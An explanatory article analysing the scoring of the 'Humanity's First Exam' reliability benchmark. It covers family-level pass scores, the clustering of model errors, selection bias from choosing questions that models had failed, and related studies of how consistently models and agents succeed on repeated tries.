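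The variants change a seed's wording, objects or layout but keep its logic. In an invented example, "How many mugs have no steam?" could become "How many candles have no flame?" The correct answer may change with the objects, so a family is looser than a set of paraphrases.

### From one right answer to sixteen

The benchmark uses several scores, which differ in how many answers must be right. Suppose a model answers each of a family's four prompts four times and gets 15 of the 16 answers right.

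| Score | What has to succeed | Result in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1 | A single answer to a prompt | 94% |
| pass⁴ | All four answers to the same prompt | 75% |
| Family pass@4 | The model solves the family at least once | 100% |
| Family pass⁴ | All 16 answers, four to each of the four prompts | 0% |

Kelly and colleagues call family pass@4 the ceiling and family pass⁴ the floor. The difference between them is the Family Reliability Gap.

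The ceiling is lenient because a model that answers a question correctly only half the time has a 94% chance of at least one success in four tries. The floor is strict because the model fails the whole family if even one of its 16 answers is wrong.

In practice, each model answered each prompt six times, without web search or code. The usual way to get a four-answer score from six answers is to average over every possible choice of four. If a model gets one of its six answers wrong, five of the 15 possible choices contain only correct answers, so the prompt scores one third. Kelly and colleagues probably did something similar, because the published family scores don't correspond to whole numbers of families. The best score, 92.4%, would be 125.7 of the 136 families.

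### Errors that cluster

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five scored 96% to 98% on a single try and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass⁴.

A drop of that kind is partly just arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets everything right is

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89 over four tries, and 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61 over sixteen.

The best models answered every question correctly in far more families than the 61% expected if their errors were spread evenly. Their errors are concentrated in certain families, and they get every question right in most of the others.

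Errors were strongly clustered for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first. It answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would have scored about 70% on family pass⁴, but it scored 92.4%. Its 2.2% error rate works out to an average of 0.35 wrong answers per set of 16. Only 7.6% of the sets contained any wrong answers, so those sets must have averaged about 4.6 each, compared with 1.2 if errors were independent.

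Astra gets about one in 45 individual answers wrong, and in about one in 13 families at least one of its 16 answers is wrong. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, writes that about one in 13 easy questions still trips up the best model on repeated tries, which is easy to misread as the error rate for a single answer.

Kim, Gu and colleagues found the same clustering in text. Their paper, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, is about measuring very rare failures, such as those of a model that is right 99.999% of the time. They gave models school maths problems built from templates and found that the failures were systematic rather than random. Sampling more heavily from the problems where failures were likely took up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling.

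A faulty answer key can also cause clustered errors, because correct answers are then marked wrong every time. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* describes label errors as pervasive in existing benchmarks and argues that they hide real failures. This is less of a worry here because humans checked the seeds, though that check would not catch a question that one reader in four reasonably interprets differently.

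### A wide range below the top

GPT-6.2 Sol, also from OpenAI, came second with 97.3% on a single try, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third with 96.8%. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored only 80.5% on family pass⁴. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. The Family Reliability Gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

The order of neighbouring models is not very reliable, because with 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of roughly four or five points either way. Kelly and colleagues calculated their own intervals by resampling whole families, which is the right unit because answers within a family tend to be right or wrong together.

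The scores also don't show that models are less consistent than people. The raters' accuracy of 90.8% is lower than the best models' single-try accuracy, though it covers only the seeds. A person with that accuracy and independent errors would get all 16 answers right in about 21% of families. People's errors probably cluster too, which would raise that figure, but measuring by how much would require repeated tests on people.

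### The effect of choosing questions that models had failed

The failure rates are higher than they would be on a random sample of easy questions, because every seed was a question that some model had already got wrong. Suppose each of the five models in the selection panel has a 1% chance of failing a question on each try. The models make 20 tries between them, and a question qualifies if at least one try fails, so this question has an 18% chance of qualifying. If the chance of failing is 20% per try, the question will qualify 99% of the time. The filter therefore removes most of the questions that models nearly always get right.

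This is close to the practice Bowman and Dahl criticised of building a test from whatever current models get wrong. It is a mild version, since one error in 20 tries is enough to qualify, and the best models still scored above 96%. The selection also used models from the first half of 2026, so it did not directly target newer ones.

Bowman and Dahl's other worry, that such tests reward a system for making different errors instead of fewer, is harder to dismiss. With only one OpenAI model on the panel, a question that Google's and Anthropic's models get wrong had 16 chances to qualify, while one that only OpenAI's gets wrong had four. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this would have helped OpenAI take first and second place. The size of the effect is unknown and may be small.

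### What the text questions show about wording

The benchmark mostly tests visual perception, and errors of this kind make up 73% of the wrong answers. The main ones are misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

That leaves at most 27% of the wrong answers for the text-only prompts, which make up 42% of the benchmark. Prompts with an image were therefore at least 1.9 times as likely to be answered incorrectly. If Astra's errors divide in the same proportions, it answered at most about 1.4% of text-only prompts incorrectly. Extra reasoning before answering also helped much more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual ones, so the remaining text errors are easier to reduce.

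Even that 1.4% does not measure sensitivity to wording, let alone to syntax. Many of the text-only families test arithmetic, rule-based symbol manipulation, or obeying constraints. Thirteen families test obeying constraints, including strict instructions about what not to do. These most closely resemble the problem with "not" in the ethics audits, but a model can understand such an instruction and still fail to follow it.

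The design also makes it hard to trace a failure to its cause. If a model gets four of a family's 16 answers wrong, it may have failed one variant all four times, which would suggest that something in that variant matters. Or it may have failed each of the four prompts once, which looks more like chance. Family pass⁴ is zero in both cases, but pass⁴ for single prompts is 75% in the first and 0% in the second. Even when a model fails a variant every time, the wording may not be the cause, because the variant may differ from its seed in its objects as well as its words.

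The text-only paraphrase experiments by Faghih and colleagues are still the better evidence on the effect of wording alone. The conflicting answers persisted under deterministic decoding, which removes random token choice, so the inconsistency had to come from the prompt. But the paraphrases changed words as well as syntax.

A version of Humanity's First Exam that tested syntax would not be hard to make. Each family could contain one question written in four structures, such as active, passive, with a clause moved to the front, and with a clause moved to the end. The four versions would have the same answer and, as far as possible, the same words. Family pass⁴ would then measure how often a model answers all four correctly.

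### Consistency on longer tasks

Kelly and colleagues restricted their benchmark to single questions so the results would reflect the model and not the tools around it. Tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, show larger gaps between what a model can do once and what it does every time.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a method for simulating physical structures. Each model attempted every task five times with each of two agent programs. Claude Opus 5 had the best score for succeeding three times out of three, at 78.8%.

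*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a steeper fall for a model with 32 billion parameters that handled simulated customer requests to a shop. A single try succeeded 81.6% of the time, but four tries all succeeded only 56.1% of the time. If errors were independent, that second figure would have been 44%, so these failures cluster too, though less than Astra's.

Stronger models seem to improve more in how consistently they solve cases than in how many they can solve at all. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), two models, Luna and Sol, each made three attempts per case to find the root cause of a fault. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, the stronger model. But the share solved on some attempts and missed on others was 32% to 36% for Luna and only 7% or 8% for Sol. A comparison based on one attempt per case would mix up these two kinds of improvement.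 With Luna, a single agent program scored from 62% to 76% across the three attempts, enough variation to reverse a ranking of methods.

### A contest to find new failures

Google DeepMind launched the benchmark together with a three-week contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. Until 15 December 2026, anyone can submit everyday questions that leading models still get wrong. The prizes are $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise, and winning questions may shape later versions of the exam.

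The entrants have much the same job as the breakers of 2017, but they write whole questions, whereas the breakers edited one supplied sentence at a time and had no access to the systems. Writing whole questions gives entrants more freedom but makes it harder to tell why a model failed. The selection effect is also stronger, because every entry is meant to defeat a current model. If later versions include many such questions, a drop in scores between versions would not mean that models had become less reliable.
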